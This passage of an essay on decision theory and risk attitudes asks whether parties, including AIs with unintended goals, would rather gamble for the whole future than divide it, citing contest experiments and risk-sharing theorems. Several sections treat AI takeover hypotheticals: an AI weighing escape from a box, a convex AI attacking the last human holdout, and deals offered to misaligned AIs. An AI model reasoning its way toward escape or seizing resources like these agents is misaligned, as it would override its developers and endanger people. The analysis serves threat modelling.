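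Before answering, Bankman-Fried assumed that the two Earths could not interact. If they were in the same universe, people might eventually have settled the second one anyway, so duplicating the Earth would not double the value. This assumption matters because the bet has only a 2 percent advantage. If the second Earth is worth less than about 96 percent of the first, a linear party should refuse to play.

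If the chance of doubling falls from 51 to 49 percent, one round is worth 0.98 Earths on average, so the same party declines and does not appear to favour gambling. At 50 percent, the average stays at one Earth for any number of rounds, and the party is indifferent between stopping and continuing. A party whose value is the square root of its resources needs a chance of about 71 percent before it will play a single round.

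Forethought gives an example in which an AI with goals that its developers did not intend has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, and the developers want it to do a task that would reduce this to 49 percent. If the AI is risk-neutral in resources, they have to promise it almost 2 percent of the universe. The share is almost 2 percent rather than 1 because it only adds to what the AI gets in the 51 percent of cases where the takeover fails. An AI with the exponential utility function that Forethought recommends would do the task for about $2.

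Small edges partly explain why risk-neutral people have a reputation for gambling. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Bankman-Fried that the richest people might eventually all be utilitarian philanthropists, because they are risk-neutral. Bankman-Fried thought there was probably something in this, and that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful and perhaps the least successful. This is plausible if risky careers pay well on average. Suppose a founder can take $1 million for certain or a 10 percent chance of $20 million. A linear party takes the chance, which is worth $2 million on average, and a square-root party takes the million. If the prize were $10 million, the linear party would be indifferent, and the theory would not predict a surplus of risk-neutral founders.

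### Four slips

Four mistakes lead from these facts to the conclusion that linear parties prefer lotteries. The simplest is to mistake willingness for preference. An agent that is indifferent between two options is willing to take either, so Bostrom's remark is correct as he worded it, but the agent is equally willing to leave the world alone. If a linear agent preferred the gamble, it would give up at least a few galaxies for the chance to take it, and it would not give up any.

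According to the textbook section *Preferences and Utility*, the standard theory includes an axiom sometimes called "no fun in gambling". It requires an agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, even if one involves an extra draw. An agent that enjoys gambling must value something besides its share of the resources.

An indifferent AI's willingness to gamble can still be a serious problem for other people. Someone bargaining with it can't predict whether it will choose the gamble or the split, so to secure its cooperation they have to offer slightly more than the gamble is worth. But the AI is easy to persuade, since any improvement to the split is enough.

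Someone with linear returns to power can also seem to favour gambling because most people are more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of no power at all. Someone with linear returns would not share this preference, so they look reckless by comparison. But the gamble also gives power over one life on average, so they are indifferent between the two options. They are less risk-averse than most people, but not risk-loving.

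The third source of confusion is an example that seems to change only the risk but also changes the odds or the offer. Salamon begins her talk with an AI in a box that can either try to escape, with an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe, or cooperate and receive a lollipop. She also reports that most people would choose a happy life in the United States over a 10 percent chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10^100 years. A linear party would gamble in both cases because the sure option is worth so little by comparison. If it counted only years of life, for example, it would value the superhuman gamble at 10^99 years. The examples show, as Salamon intended, how much a cautious party will give up for safety. They don't show what a linear party would do if the sure option were 80 percent of the universe in the first case or 10^99 years in the second.

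*Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reproduces a report of what Judge Kaplan said about Bankman-Fried in March 2024, when he was in court for defrauding FTX's customers. Kaplan described him as "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on Earth, which leaves out the second Earth he stood to win and the 51 percent chance of winning it. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent to staking the Earth on a fair coin if the prize were a second Earth, and would refuse if there were no prize. Kaplan was judging a man's conduct and did not need to state the odds precisely, but his version makes risk neutrality sound like a desire to gamble at any odds.

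The last mistake is to treat the lack of an insurance motive as a reason not to divide the resources. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers that each have an even chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep 1. If both have utility logarithmic in resources, each would prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the race. An agreement that gives each 5,000 is therefore far better for both.

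Removing the risk benefits a party only if its returns diminish. If returns are linear, the benefit is zero rather than negative. This takes away one reason to divide, but it does not give the party a reason to race.

Two linear powers in the same example would prefer the race by only half a unit, because it is worth 5,000.5 units to each of them and the agreement is worth 5,000. The race distributes 10,001 units because the loser keeps 1, whereas the agreement distributes 10,000. If the agreement also divided the extra unit, the powers would be indifferent.

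Insurance can also make a risk-neutral person look like a gambler. Suppose a house worth $200,000 has a 1 percent chance of burning down this year, for an average loss of $2,000. Insurers have to cover their costs, so they charge $2,400. A risk-neutral owner would refuse the policy at that price, but would buy it for $1,900 and be indifferent at $2,000. An owner who enjoyed the risk, and so had increasing returns to money, would refuse it even at $2,000. Tomasik also identifies agents with increasing returns as the ones that would rather fight for everything than compromise, and he thinks they are rare.

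## Increasing returns and all-or-nothing thresholds

Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If the agent controls all the matter M within reach, it can build one brain worth M². With half the matter, it can build a brain worth (M/2)², a quarter as much. A coin toss for all the matter has an expected value of M²/2, so the agent strictly prefers the toss to an equal split.

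A party that values a share at its square would want about 71 percent of the matter for certain before giving up a fair coin toss for all of it. It would also swap a guaranteed half for any chance above 25 percent of getting everything.

Suppose two such agents want to fill their giant brains with different kinds of happiness. Each would need 71 percent of the matter to do as well as with the coin toss. Those shares add up to 142 percent, so no division is as good for both of them as the toss. With ten equal claimants, a sure tenth is worth 0.01 to each, while a one-in-ten chance at all of it is worth 0.1.

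### Goals that need more than half

A party can also prefer the lottery because anything less than a large share is useless to it. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its item makes up at least 60 percent of the accessible universe, and 0 otherwise. An equal split gives both of them 0, while a fair coin toss for everything gives each an expected utility of 0.5.

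The two AIs have to toss the coin before they hand control to a single successor. Suppose they instead build a new AI that maximises the sum of their two utilities. If it thinks it has a 90 percent chance of making enough staples and an 89 percent chance of making enough paperclips, it will make staples and ignore paperclips. The paperclip AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. The successor has no reason to toss a coin itself, because an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a random choice between two options to the better one. The AIs can avoid this by tossing a coin they both trust and then building a successor with only the winner's goal.

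When claims are unequal, the same threshold can lead the parties to prefer different options. If the paperclip AI has a 70 percent claim, it prefers the split, which guarantees its success, to the lottery, which gives it only a 70 percent chance. The staple AI has a 30 percent claim and gets nothing useful from the split, so it prefers the lottery. If the claims are equal and each AI needs only 40 percent of the universe, both prefer the split because it fully satisfies them.

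With three parties, a lottery for everything may not be the best lottery. Suppose each party needs 40 of 100 star systems. An equal split gives each about 33, which is useless. A lottery for all 100 gives each party a one-third chance of success. But if the parties draw lots to pick one loser and give the other two 50 systems each, everyone's chance rises to two-thirds. *Negatively dependent optimal risk sharing* (2024) calls this kind of arrangement a scapegoat allocation, and reports that when every agent's utility jumps at a threshold, such allocations maximise the probability of clearing it.

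A party with a threshold does not have increasing returns everywhere. Once the paperclip AI has 60 percent for certain, it will refuse any gamble that could leave it with less. A party prefers the lottery whenever it values its sure share at less than the chord test requires. Suppose a party can do nothing useful with the first 40 percent of the resources and has diminishing returns after that, with a value of √((s − 0.4)/0.6) for larger shares s. A sure half is worth about 0.41 to it, so it prefers a fair toss for everything, which is worth 0.5. If only the first 30 percent were useless and the rest of the curve had the same shape, half would be worth about 0.53 and it would prefer to divide.

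Parties may also be unsure where their thresholds lie. The value of a sure half is the probability that half is enough. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, this probability is one half and the party is indifferent, like a party with linear returns. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, a sure half has only a 25 percent chance of being enough, and the party prefers the toss. A threshold therefore gives a party with an equal claim a reason to gamble only if it thinks half will probably fall short.

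### Why people buy lottery tickets

In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed a utility curve with diminishing returns at low and high incomes and increasing returns in between. Someone with an income near the bottom of the middle range would insure against becoming poorer and also pay for a small chance of becoming much richer.

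Yew-Kwang Ng suggested in 1965 that indivisible purchases could cause this bend. Suppose a student has $5,000 and wants to take a course that costs $10,000. Half a course is worth little, so the student might sensibly stake the money on a fair double-or-nothing bet, even if everything else they buy has diminishing returns.

The student could also borrow the money or save up for the course, which weakens the explanation for most shoppers. Factions dividing all existing resources can't borrow from anyone else, so indivisible goals may matter more to them.

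Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* that Friedman and Savage's proposal did not work empirically. Most people avoid risk when they have a moderate or high chance of a gain, and seek it when the chance is small. No expected-utility maximiser behaves this way, so Lauzier and colleagues turn to rank-dependent utility, a relative of Buchak's theory that also replaces probabilities with weights.

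A standard formula for these weights, with the average estimate of its one parameter, gives a 10 percent chance a weight of about 17 percent and a 50 percent chance a weight of about 46 percent. Someone who weights chances this way and values money linearly would rather hold a lottery for $100 with nine other people than split it equally. With only one other person, they would rather split the money than toss a coin for it.

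Lauzier and colleagues prove a version of this for groups. If there are at least eight people with these weights and the sums are modest, an equal-odds draw for the whole amount is efficient. If the sums are large enough, and the value people place on money flattens out, everyone prefers to divide them equally. They cite an experiment by Chark and colleagues, who used Chinese state lotteries to offer people a 1 in 100,000 chance of about $1 million and found that they were mostly cautious. The popularity of lottery tickets is therefore poor evidence that two parties with equal claims would gamble for the whole future.

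Bitcoin miners face a similar choice. A miner with little computing power can work alone for a tiny chance of a whole reward, or join a pool that shares the rewards. *Negatively dependent optimal risk sharing* reports that small miners who weight probabilities this way never join a pool, unlike risk-averse miners. Pools produce most of the world's bitcoin, so real miners seem more cautious than this result would suggest.

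### How risk-seekers share efficiently

The main theorems of Lauzier and colleagues are about risk-seekers who follow expected utility theory, such as Tomasik's agent. They assume that the agents agree on the probabilities, care only about their own payoffs, always prefer more to less, and have a randomising device, such as a die, whose results are independent of the total to be shared. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no other allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off.

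The researchers set a floor of 0 on every payoff and describe it as ruin. Without a floor, two risk-seekers could always do better by raising the stakes, so no allocation would be efficient.

The proof of their first theorem essentially replaces any allocation with a proportional lottery. If an allocation gives Alice 30 units and Bob 70, they instead draw for all 100 units, with a 30 percent chance for Alice and a 70 percent chance for Bob. Each person's average payoff stays the same, but the possible payoffs are more spread out, which a risk-seeker likes at least as much.

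If all the agents are strictly risk-seeking, every efficient allocation therefore gives the entire total to one agent in each outcome. Lauzier and colleagues call this a jackpot allocation. If the total is fixed, every jackpot allocation is also efficient, even one in which Alice has a 99 percent chance and Bob has 1 percent. Efficiency therefore requires a draw among risk-seekers but doesn't determine the odds.

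For strictly risk-averse agents, by contrast, efficient allocations are comonotonic, meaning that everyone's payoff rises and falls with the total. If the total is fixed, nobody bears any risk, and every riskless division is efficient, however unequal.

On a graph of the two parties' values, the lotteries still lie on the straight line between the two total victories, but the splits lie on it only if returns are linear. The splits lie below the line if both parties value a share at its square, and above it if both value a share at its square root.

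When the total is uncertain and the risk-seekers have different utility functions, they can do better than a coin toss. In one example, the total x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first agent's utility is 3x² and the second's is 4x³, so the second cares relatively more about large totals. If a coin toss independent of the total decides who takes everything, their expected utilities add up to 1, however the coin is weighted. If instead the first agent takes everything when the total is below three-quarters and the second takes everything when it is above, their expected utilities are about 0.42 and 0.68. With a coin that gave the first agent 0.42, the second would get only 0.58.

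Risk-seekers would also arrive at a lottery by trading. Suppose they all have the same utility function and begin with 50, 30 and 20 percent of a fixed total. If they can buy and sell bets in a competitive market, they can end up with a lottery in which their chances of winning match those shares, and each of them would be equally well off in any other market equilibrium. Lauzier and colleagues had to limit each agent's holdings to the total supply to get this result, because otherwise the market has no equilibrium.

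In a population with both risk-seeking and risk-averse members, the risk-seekers draw lots for their group's share, while the risk-averse members divide theirs so that their payoffs rise and fall together. In one example with a fixed total, the risk-averse group always gets three-quarters, and the risk-seekers draw lots for the remaining quarter.

### Whether a trained AI could have convex values

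*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an essay published online in March 2024, considers whether AI systems with unintended goals would have diminishing (concave) or increasing (convex) returns to resources. It gives one general reason to expect diminishing returns. An agent takes the best opportunities first, which leaves it with less valuable ones.

The essay also gives two reasons to take convex values seriously. First, an AI might learn to seize control of its own reward signal and try to make the number as large as possible. Each extra bit of memory would double the largest number it could store, and so double its utility. Second, in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good performance, progress slows once the system has found the easy improvements. Its designers might then raise the rewards for further progress to keep it searching.

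Neither reason is strong. The doubling depends on how the AI writes its numbers, because a short expression can name a number too large to write out in full. And a larger reward for a harder solution doesn't mean the AI will value a second galaxy more than the first. The essay's author later came to doubt the second argument too, since rapidly rising rewards would mostly teach a system to delay finding the solution, but still thought that fierce competition might produce convex values, because a contestant who is slightly better than the rest can win everything.

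Developers may be able to influence the outcome. Forethought suggests offering an AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10, and training it to choose according to a desired utility function. In Forethought's initial experiments on language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

However, low-stakes choices alone reveal little about how an AI values large amounts. Forethought describes an AI that is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so it looks almost risk-neutral. But its utility levels off at large amounts, so it would prefer a 51 percent chance of about $4 million to a 50 percent chance of the universe. An AI with convex values can look just as neutral. If it already has $1 million and its utility is the square of its wealth, it would pay only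 about 50 cents for a fair coin flip to win or lose $1,000.

### Whether such agents gamble themselves away

Some readers of the essay argued that convex AIs are not much of a worry, because they would soon lose everything. A convex agent accepts any fair double-or-nothing bet, and the chance of winning twenty of them in a row is about one in a million. On this view, people will almost never meet a convex AI with real power.

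The argument works best for bets that destroy the stake. For example, an AI that makes a reckless attempt to escape from its developers may be shut down. But when agents bet against each other, the loser's resources go to the winner. Lauzier and colleagues' theorem implies that if a million convex AIs with equal resources gambled among themselves until none of them wanted to continue, one of them would own everything.

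Opportunities for such bets may also be scarce. One reader pointed out that an agent needs someone to gamble with, and has no reason to keep gambling once it has all the resources. The essay's author doubted that a lone superintelligence with many copies would often have the chance to gain a lot by risking its survival. In a single draw for the whole universe, a convex party gambles once and then either has everything or has nothing left to bet.

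Another reader of *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggested that repeated play would make any rational agent cautious because of the Kelly criterion, which sets the fraction of one's wealth to bet so as to maximise its long-run growth rate. In Cowen's game, with a 51 percent chance of doubling the stake, that fraction is 2 percent each round. After ten rounds, someone who follows the rule has 1.004 times their starting wealth on average, compared with 1.22 times for someone who bets everything each time.

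A linear party prefers to bet everything, and a convex party prefers this even more strongly. The Kelly criterion therefore helps predict which parties will survive many bets, but it does not give a convex party a reason to change its preferences.

### Bargaining with better odds

The essay includes a story about an AI whose utility doubles with each additional unit of resources. It controls the whole world except for one townhouse, where the last human has a bomb that could destroy the accessible universe. The AI estimates that it has a one in 80 billion chance of seizing the townhouse. The extra space would multiply its utility by far more than 80 billion, so it attacks, and the bomb goes off.

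One reader replied that the human could have made a deal. If a theft would succeed once in 8 billion tries, the human can offer the AI a draw with a one-in-7-billion chance of winning the townhouse, on condition that if it loses, it shuts down and returns the world. The AI prefers the deal because its odds are better. The human prefers it too, since almost every outcome restores the world instead of destroying it.

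The same approach works with less extreme agents. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of taking over the universe, and it has increasing returns, with utility equal to the square of its share. To get it to cooperate, its developers would have to guarantee it more than 10 percent of the universe or give it a 1.1 percent chance of everything. If the developers' utility is the square root of their share, a guaranteed 90 percent is worth about 0.95 to them and a 98.9 percent chance of everything is worth 0.989, so both sides do better with the lottery.

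These deals require the loser to honour the result, which is difficult when the loser is a powerful AI. Two AIs with convex utility would face the same problem. One reader imagined that they would trade by flipping a coin weighted by their relative power, with the loser handing everything over to the winner.

Agents with different attitudes to risk can trade without tossing a coin if they are already uncertain about their wealth. In another of the essay's stories, Amicus has diminishing returns to money and his friend Vespasian has increasing returns. They are equally likely to end up with 10 gold coins each or 40 each. Vespasian promises to give Amicus some coins, for example 5, if they end up with 10 each, and Amicus promises to give Vespasian the same number if they end up with 40 each. If Amicus's utility is the square root of his wealth and Vespasian's is the square of his, exchanging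 promises of 5 coins raises Amicus's expected utility from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025.

### How rare convex parties are

Tomasik thinks convex agents are rare, although he advises caution about the possibility. The deep ecologists and animal welfarists in his example both have diminishing returns, because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first.

His own example of a convex agent may also be less convex than it looks. A brain can only work as a single mind if its parts can communicate, and a signal takes 110 million years to cross the Virgo Supercluster. If the largest workable brain used a billionth of the matter within reach, the agent would build a billion brains with all the matter and half a billion with half of it. Its returns would be linear at the scale of the universe, so it would be indifferent between the toss and the split.

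Thresholds are harder to dismiss, since a goal could require a single project that uses most of the available resources. But a party whose goal consists of many separate projects can first complete the ones that need the fewest resources, which produces diminishing returns even if each project is all-or-nothing.

Evidence about losses counts against Tomasik's judgement. Lauzier and colleagues report that people usually seek risk when they face losses, unless the losses are improbable, and cite Kühberger's 1998 review of 136 studies along with more recent work. In a 2021 experiment by Grimm and colleagues, people preferred to share risks when they stood to gain and to gamble when they stood to lose. Lauzier and colleagues also give the example of Nick Leeson, a derivatives dealer who kept gambling to recover his losses until he ruined Barings Bank in 1995.

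People judge losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. A faction that regarded the whole future as rightfully its own might see an equal split as the loss of half, and prefer to toss a coin for all of it. It could have this preference even if its returns to resources were linear or diminishing when it saw the same share as a gain. The experiments were about people and money, so they can't show how common this attitude would be among factions or AIs.

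Convex parties may also be more common among those who refuse to compromise than among parties in general. Suppose 1 party in 100 has increasing returns and always turns down a fair division, while the other 99 turn one down 1 percent of the time, perhaps because they overestimate their chances of winning. About half of all refusals would then come from the convex party.

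## Valuing victory itself

A party can value every star system equally and still prefer the lottery if it also values winning. For example, a religious movement might want to convert planets. It values two converted planets exactly twice as much as one, but it values converting every planet at more than the sum of the planets. Suppose a partial share s is worth s to the movement and the whole is worth 1 + v, where v is a bonus for complete victory. The proportional lottery, which gives it everything with probability p, is then worth p(1 + v), and the proportional split, which gives it a guaranteed share p, is worth p. The lottery is worth pv more, so the movement prefers it whenever v is above zero.

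If the bonus for winning is 0.1 and the odds are even, the lottery is worth 0.55 to the movement, which would give it up only for a guaranteed share of at least 55 percent of the resources. A rival with the same bonus would also want at least 55 percent, so no division could satisfy both.

If only one party has a bonus, a draw can still be better for both than an equal split. Suppose Alice has a bonus of 0.1, Bob has none, and their claims are equal. They could agree on a draw that gives Alice a 48 percent chance and Bob a 52 percent chance. The draw is worth 0.528 to Alice and 0.52 to Bob, while an equal split is worth 0.5 to each.

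The bonus comes all at once, with the last unit of resources. A movement with a bonus of 0.1 that already held 99 percent of the universe would accept almost a 10 percent risk of losing everything to get the last 1 percent. A party with linear returns and no bonus would accept only a 1 percent risk.

The value of a lottery also depends on what counts as winning. If the bonus is for controlling everything, a party has little chance of earning it through a series of small draws. Two fair draws for half the resources each are worth 0.525 to the movement, and ten draws for a tenth each are worth barely more than 0.5. But a party might instead enjoy each separate win. If every win added 0.1, however small the prize, the ten draws would be worth 1, and the party would want as many draws as possible, even ones with no prize.

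A party may also want everything because it would then have no border to guard. Dividing the resources creates this burden only if the border is unsafe, so avoiding it isn't part of the victory bonus.

### Wanting to beat a rival

Unlike valuing victory itself, rivalry often leaves a party indifferent between the lottery and the split. Suppose a party values its own share minus its rival's. With equal claims, the lottery gives it either 1 or −1, for an average of 0, and the equal split also gives it 0. If it has a 70 percent claim, the lottery and a 70/30 split are both worth 0.4.

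The strength of the rivalry makes no difference. If the party subtracts k times the rival's share, its value is

s − k(1 − s) = (1 + k)s − k,

which is a straight line. Someone who hated their rival enough to set k at 100 would still be indifferent between the lottery and the split.

Suppose a party gets a bonus v for total victory and suffers a penalty d for total defeat, and that a division counts as neither. It prefers the lottery when pv is greater than (1 − p)d. If the bonus and the penalty are equal, a party with even odds is indifferent, but with unequal claims the stronger party prefers the lottery and the weaker party prefers to divide. If the penalty is twice the bonus, a party prefers the lottery only when its chance is above two-thirds, so two such parties can never both prefer it.

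This penalty differs from the −50 value of getting nothing in the earlier example, where a linear party was still indifferent. There, each star system the party received improved the outcome by the same amount, whereas a penalty for defeat disappears entirely once the party has any guaranteed share.

A party might care only about who is ahead. Suppose having more than the rival is worth 1, having less is worth 0 and a tie is worth 0.5. Two parties with equal claims are then indifferent, since both options are worth 0.5. If the claims are 70 and 30 percent, a 70–30 split leaves the weaker party behind for certain, while the lottery gives it a 30 percent chance of being ahead. The weaker party therefore prefers the lottery, and the stronger party prefers the split. These preferences reverse when a bonus for victory comes with an equal penalty for defeat.

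Other people dislike being behind but get no pleasure from being ahead. If their value falls in proportion to how far they trail, they prefer the split to the lottery, whatever the size of their claim. A party with a 30 percent claim trails by 40 points under the split, but in the lottery it trails by 100 points 70 percent of the time, or 70 points on average.

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, give some idea of how common these attitudes are. They asked 144 Purdue students to choose between payments for themselves and a stranger. When their own payment was $2 either way, 42 percent preferred the stranger to get $2 rather than $4, but only 15 percent preferred the stranger to get $1 rather than $2. Most of the 42 percent therefore seem to have disliked being behind rather than acted out of spite, which gives them a reason to divide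 the prize. Few gave up money to avoid being behind, since 85 percent chose $3 for themselves and $5 for the stranger over $2 each.

### Contests for a prize or for a share

Economists have tested whether people value victory itself by having them compete for money. Most of these experiments use a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Each player spends money or effort that they cannot get back, and one player wins the prize. A player who accounts for 30 percent of the total has a 30 percent chance of winning.

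In a variant of the game, a player who would have a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery instead receives 30 percent of the prize for certain. Expected earnings are the same in both versions for any set of bids, so risk-neutral players who care only about their own money should bid the same amount in both. If players bid more in the lottery, something besides expected earnings must explain the difference.

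We can calculate how much they should bid. When n players each bid e for a prize V, and each unit of effort costs one unit of money, a player who adds a little to their bid raises their chance by (n − 1)/(n²e) per unit. They stop adding when the extra chance is worth exactly what it costs, which gives

e = (n − 1)V/n².

Four players competing for 80 units should each bid 15. This is the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing their own bid alone.

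A bonus for winning, worth w in money, would change the predicted bid in the lottery to (n − 1)(V + w)/n² but would not change it for the shared prize. Spite would raise the predicted bid in both versions, and two players who each subtract k times their rival's earnings from their own should bid (1 + k)V/4 in either one. Comparing the lottery with the shared prize therefore helps to separate valuing the win itself from wanting a rival to earn less.

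Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, ran this comparison with 144 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student played 30 contests in randomly changing groups of four, for a prize of 80 tokens. Half of the students competed for the whole prize in a lottery, and half shared it. Within each half, some paid a constant cost per unit bid and others paid a cost that rose with the square of their bid. In theory, risk-neutral players would bid 15 in all four versions.

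Cason and colleagues had each of their 144 students play 20 rounds of each version, in pairs, for 100 tokens. To reflect that effort does not always bring results, a computer multiplied each bid by a random number before calculating the chances or shares. Half of the students played with a narrow range of random numbers and half with a wide range.

| Contest | Predicted bid | Average bid, lottery | Average bid, shared prize |
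|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, constant cost | 15.0 | 26.2 | 23.0 |
| Four players, rising cost | 15.0 | 29.0 | 17.7 |
| Two players, narrow random range | 34.6 | 51.3 | 45.2 |
| Two players, wide random range | 31.1 | 46.1 | 42.4 |

People bid more for the lottery than for the shared prize in every row, as we would expect if they valued winning, although the difference in the first row could easily be chance. But they also bid more than predicted for the shared prize, which nobody could win outright. In three of the four rows, this overbidding was between 63 and 75 percent as large as the overbidding for the lottery, and a bonus for total victory can explain only the difference between the two.

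Overbidding caused people in the four-player experiment to lose money on average in three of the four versions. In the pairs with a narrow random range, players earned an average of 19.7 tokens per round from the lottery and 27.1 from the shared prize, compared with 38 from either in equilibrium.

Attitudes to risk probably don't explain why people bid more in the lottery. More than 60 percent of the students in Cason and colleagues' experiment were risk-averse when choosing between sure sums and gambles, and they bid less than the others, particularly in the lottery.

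### Bidding for a prize of nothing

A more direct way to measure how much people value winning itself is to offer a prize worth nothing. Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, did this at the end of an experiment in which groups of four students competed in lotteries for 120 tokens, or $2. The students knew that they would pay for their bids and that the winner would only be told they had won. About 42 percent still bid something, and about 12 percent bid more than 50 cents.

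When the prize was worth nothing, the average bid was 11.8 tokens. In Tullock's model, players would bid this much if winning itself were worth 62.9 tokens to them, or about $1.05. Adding this value to the 120-token prize raises the predicted bid from 22.5 to 34.3 tokens, close to the students' actual average of 34.1.

The match is impressive, but a love of winning can't explain all the overbidding. The students who bid nothing for the empty prize, and so showed no love of winning, still bid an average of 31.3 tokens when there was money to win. Whatever explains their overbidding might also explain much of the overbidding by the other students.

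Sheremeta also compared the single contest with a knockout version, in which two pairs competed and the winners met in a final. In theory a group should spend 90 tokens in either version, but groups spent 136 in the single contest and 170 in the knockout. The higher spending in the knockout makes sense if people enjoy each win, because the champion wins twice.

The knockout also selected for keen competitors, since people who bid more in the first round were more likely to reach the final. In extra sessions, Sheremeta had a computer choose the first-round bids at random, and the average bid in the final fell from 47.2 to 35.3. This suggests that the factions left at the end of a long struggle for control may value victory more than factions in general.

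Cason and colleagues repeated the test with the empty prize, and nearly 60 percent of their students bid something. The 15 students who each gave up at least $1.50 for the empty prize bid 9.4 tokens more than the others in the lottery, but they also bid 9.1 tokens more for the shared prize. Their bids for the empty prize may therefore reflect a general eagerness to bid, or pleasure in getting the larger share, rather than a love of total victory. Across all the students, however, bids for the empty prize were about twice as strongly related to bids in the lottery as to bids for the shared prize, which is some evidence for a specific love of winning.

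### Other explanations for overbidding

People may overbid because a lottery makes it hard to learn from experience. A foolish bid can win, a sensible one can lose, and the other players keep changing their bids. Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, tested this by removing both sources of confusion. He shared the prize instead of drawing for it and told players after each round what they would have earned from other bids. Average bids matched the prediction only when he did both. When he only shared the prize, people still bid too much.

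Masiliūnas also reversed the contest, so that money spent on it earned a sure share and money held back bought a chance at a separate prize. People who love winning should bid less than predicted in this version. People who are only slow to learn should deviate from the prediction whenever chance affects their earnings, whether it applies to the money they bid or the money they keep. Learning explained the results better overall, but the love of winning and misjudged odds helped explain the differences between the versions that involved chance.

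Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, looked for motives in what people wrote. In their experiment, 188 students bid up to 10 tokens, worth 50 cents each, for a prize of 8 tokens. A risk-neutral player who wants only to make money should never bid more than 2, whatever the rival does, but the average bid was 4. The students expected their rivals to bid about 3.9, close to the actual average, and the best response to that is about 1.7.

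The students then entered another contest in teams of two, and each sent their partner a suggested bid and a message explaining it. Depending on who classified them, 22 to 29 of the 188 messages emphasised winning without weighing the cost. The students who wrote these messages had bid about 1.9 tokens more than others when competing alone, after adjusting for attitudes to risk, reasoning test scores and several other measures.

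With the same adjustments, people's bids for a prize worth nothing did not reliably predict how much they bid when competing alone, though they did predict the bids they suggested to their partners. Bruner and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy winning only when there is something to win. They also report that a 2018 study by Sheremeta, which tested many explanations together, found that impulsiveness was the main cause of overbidding. Spite seems less important, since people bid about as much against a robot as against another person.

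Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed 39 results from 30 experiments and found that overbidding, as a percentage of the predicted bid, rose by about 21 percentage points with each additional player. A fixed bonus for winning cannot explain this, because a bonus worth half the prize should lead people to overbid by 50 percent however many rivals they face. The bonus would have to grow with the number of rivals, perhaps because beating nine people is more satisfying than beating one.

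Chowdhury and Marini also found more overbidding in contests that people played only once than in repeated ones, which they attribute to inexperience. A struggle for the whole future would happen only once, so its participants could not learn from earlier rounds. But these findings are tentative, because the 30 experiments took place in only five Western countries and the analysis gives small and large experiments equal weight.

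### From a few dollars to the whole future

These experiments show that people often compete as if winning were worth more than the prize, probably in part because of enjoyment, confusion and impulsiveness. They are weaker evidence about whether people prefer a lottery or a split, because the researchers assigned people to one or the other and measured how hard they competed. Someone who bids heavily in a lottery might still prefer a guaranteed share. Chowdhury and colleagues mention an experiment by Morgan and others in which people could choose which contest to enter, and some chose the risky kind while others chose the safe kind.

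The small prizes are a bigger problem. The students at Purdue and in Bruner and colleagues' experiment competed for between $2 and $4. Sheremeta estimated the pleasure of winning at $1.05, about half of a $2 prize. At larger stakes, that pleasure could still be worth about $1.05, or it could grow to about half of the larger prize.

If the pleasure of winning is always worth half the prize, a party with an even chance of controlling the universe would refuse any guaranteed share below 75 percent. If it is worth about a dollar whatever the prize, it adds less than a millionth to a prize of $2 million. A bonus that small would break a tie in favour of the lottery, but even a tiny advantage of dividing would outweigh it. We would need experiments with prizes of very different sizes to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

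The experiments are even weaker evidence about AI systems. An AI might value victory because of its training or the goal its developers gave it, but students' enjoyment of winning is no evidence that it would. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would value winning only as a way to make more paperclips.

### Sacred values

Some people refuse to divide something because they consider it sacred. Tomasik notes that offering them money to give it up seems to make them less willing to compromise. The usual examples are holy lands and abortion, but he says the same attitude can develop around modern issues such as Iran's nuclear programme. He is summarising others' work, and refers readers to the psychologist Philip Tetlock for research on how people trade off sacred values.

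A victory bonus never makes a party like an offer less because the offer is larger. A party with a bonus of 0.1 and an even chance of winning rejects a sure 50 percent and accepts 56 percent. Even if its bonus were so large that it rejected every share short of the whole, a better offer would not offend it. A party with a sacred value, however, seems to find the offer of payment itself insulting. For example, a community might accept half of a disputed region but consider it a disgrace to take money for the other half. If the disgrace is as bad for it as losing a fifth of the region, adding a payment worth a tenth of the region makes the deal worse.

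Such a community might not prefer a lottery. It might think that staking a holy site on a coin toss is as shameful as selling it, and refuse both. But if its members believe that God decides how the lots fall, they might accept a lottery even though they would never accept a sale.

Tomasik adds that people are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another, so compromise with them is possible but must involve more than one kind of good. For example, two communities that would not take money for their claims might each drop their claim to the other's shrine. With s, every unit of resources is interchangeable, so it cannot represent this kind of exchange. A movement that considers one planet holy may not give it up for a thousand extra star systems, but it may bargain over everything else if its rivals recognise its claim to the planet.

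## What dividing, fighting and trading do to the total

A party with linear returns and no wish to win for its own sake can still strictly prefer one method to another if the choice of method changes the total available.

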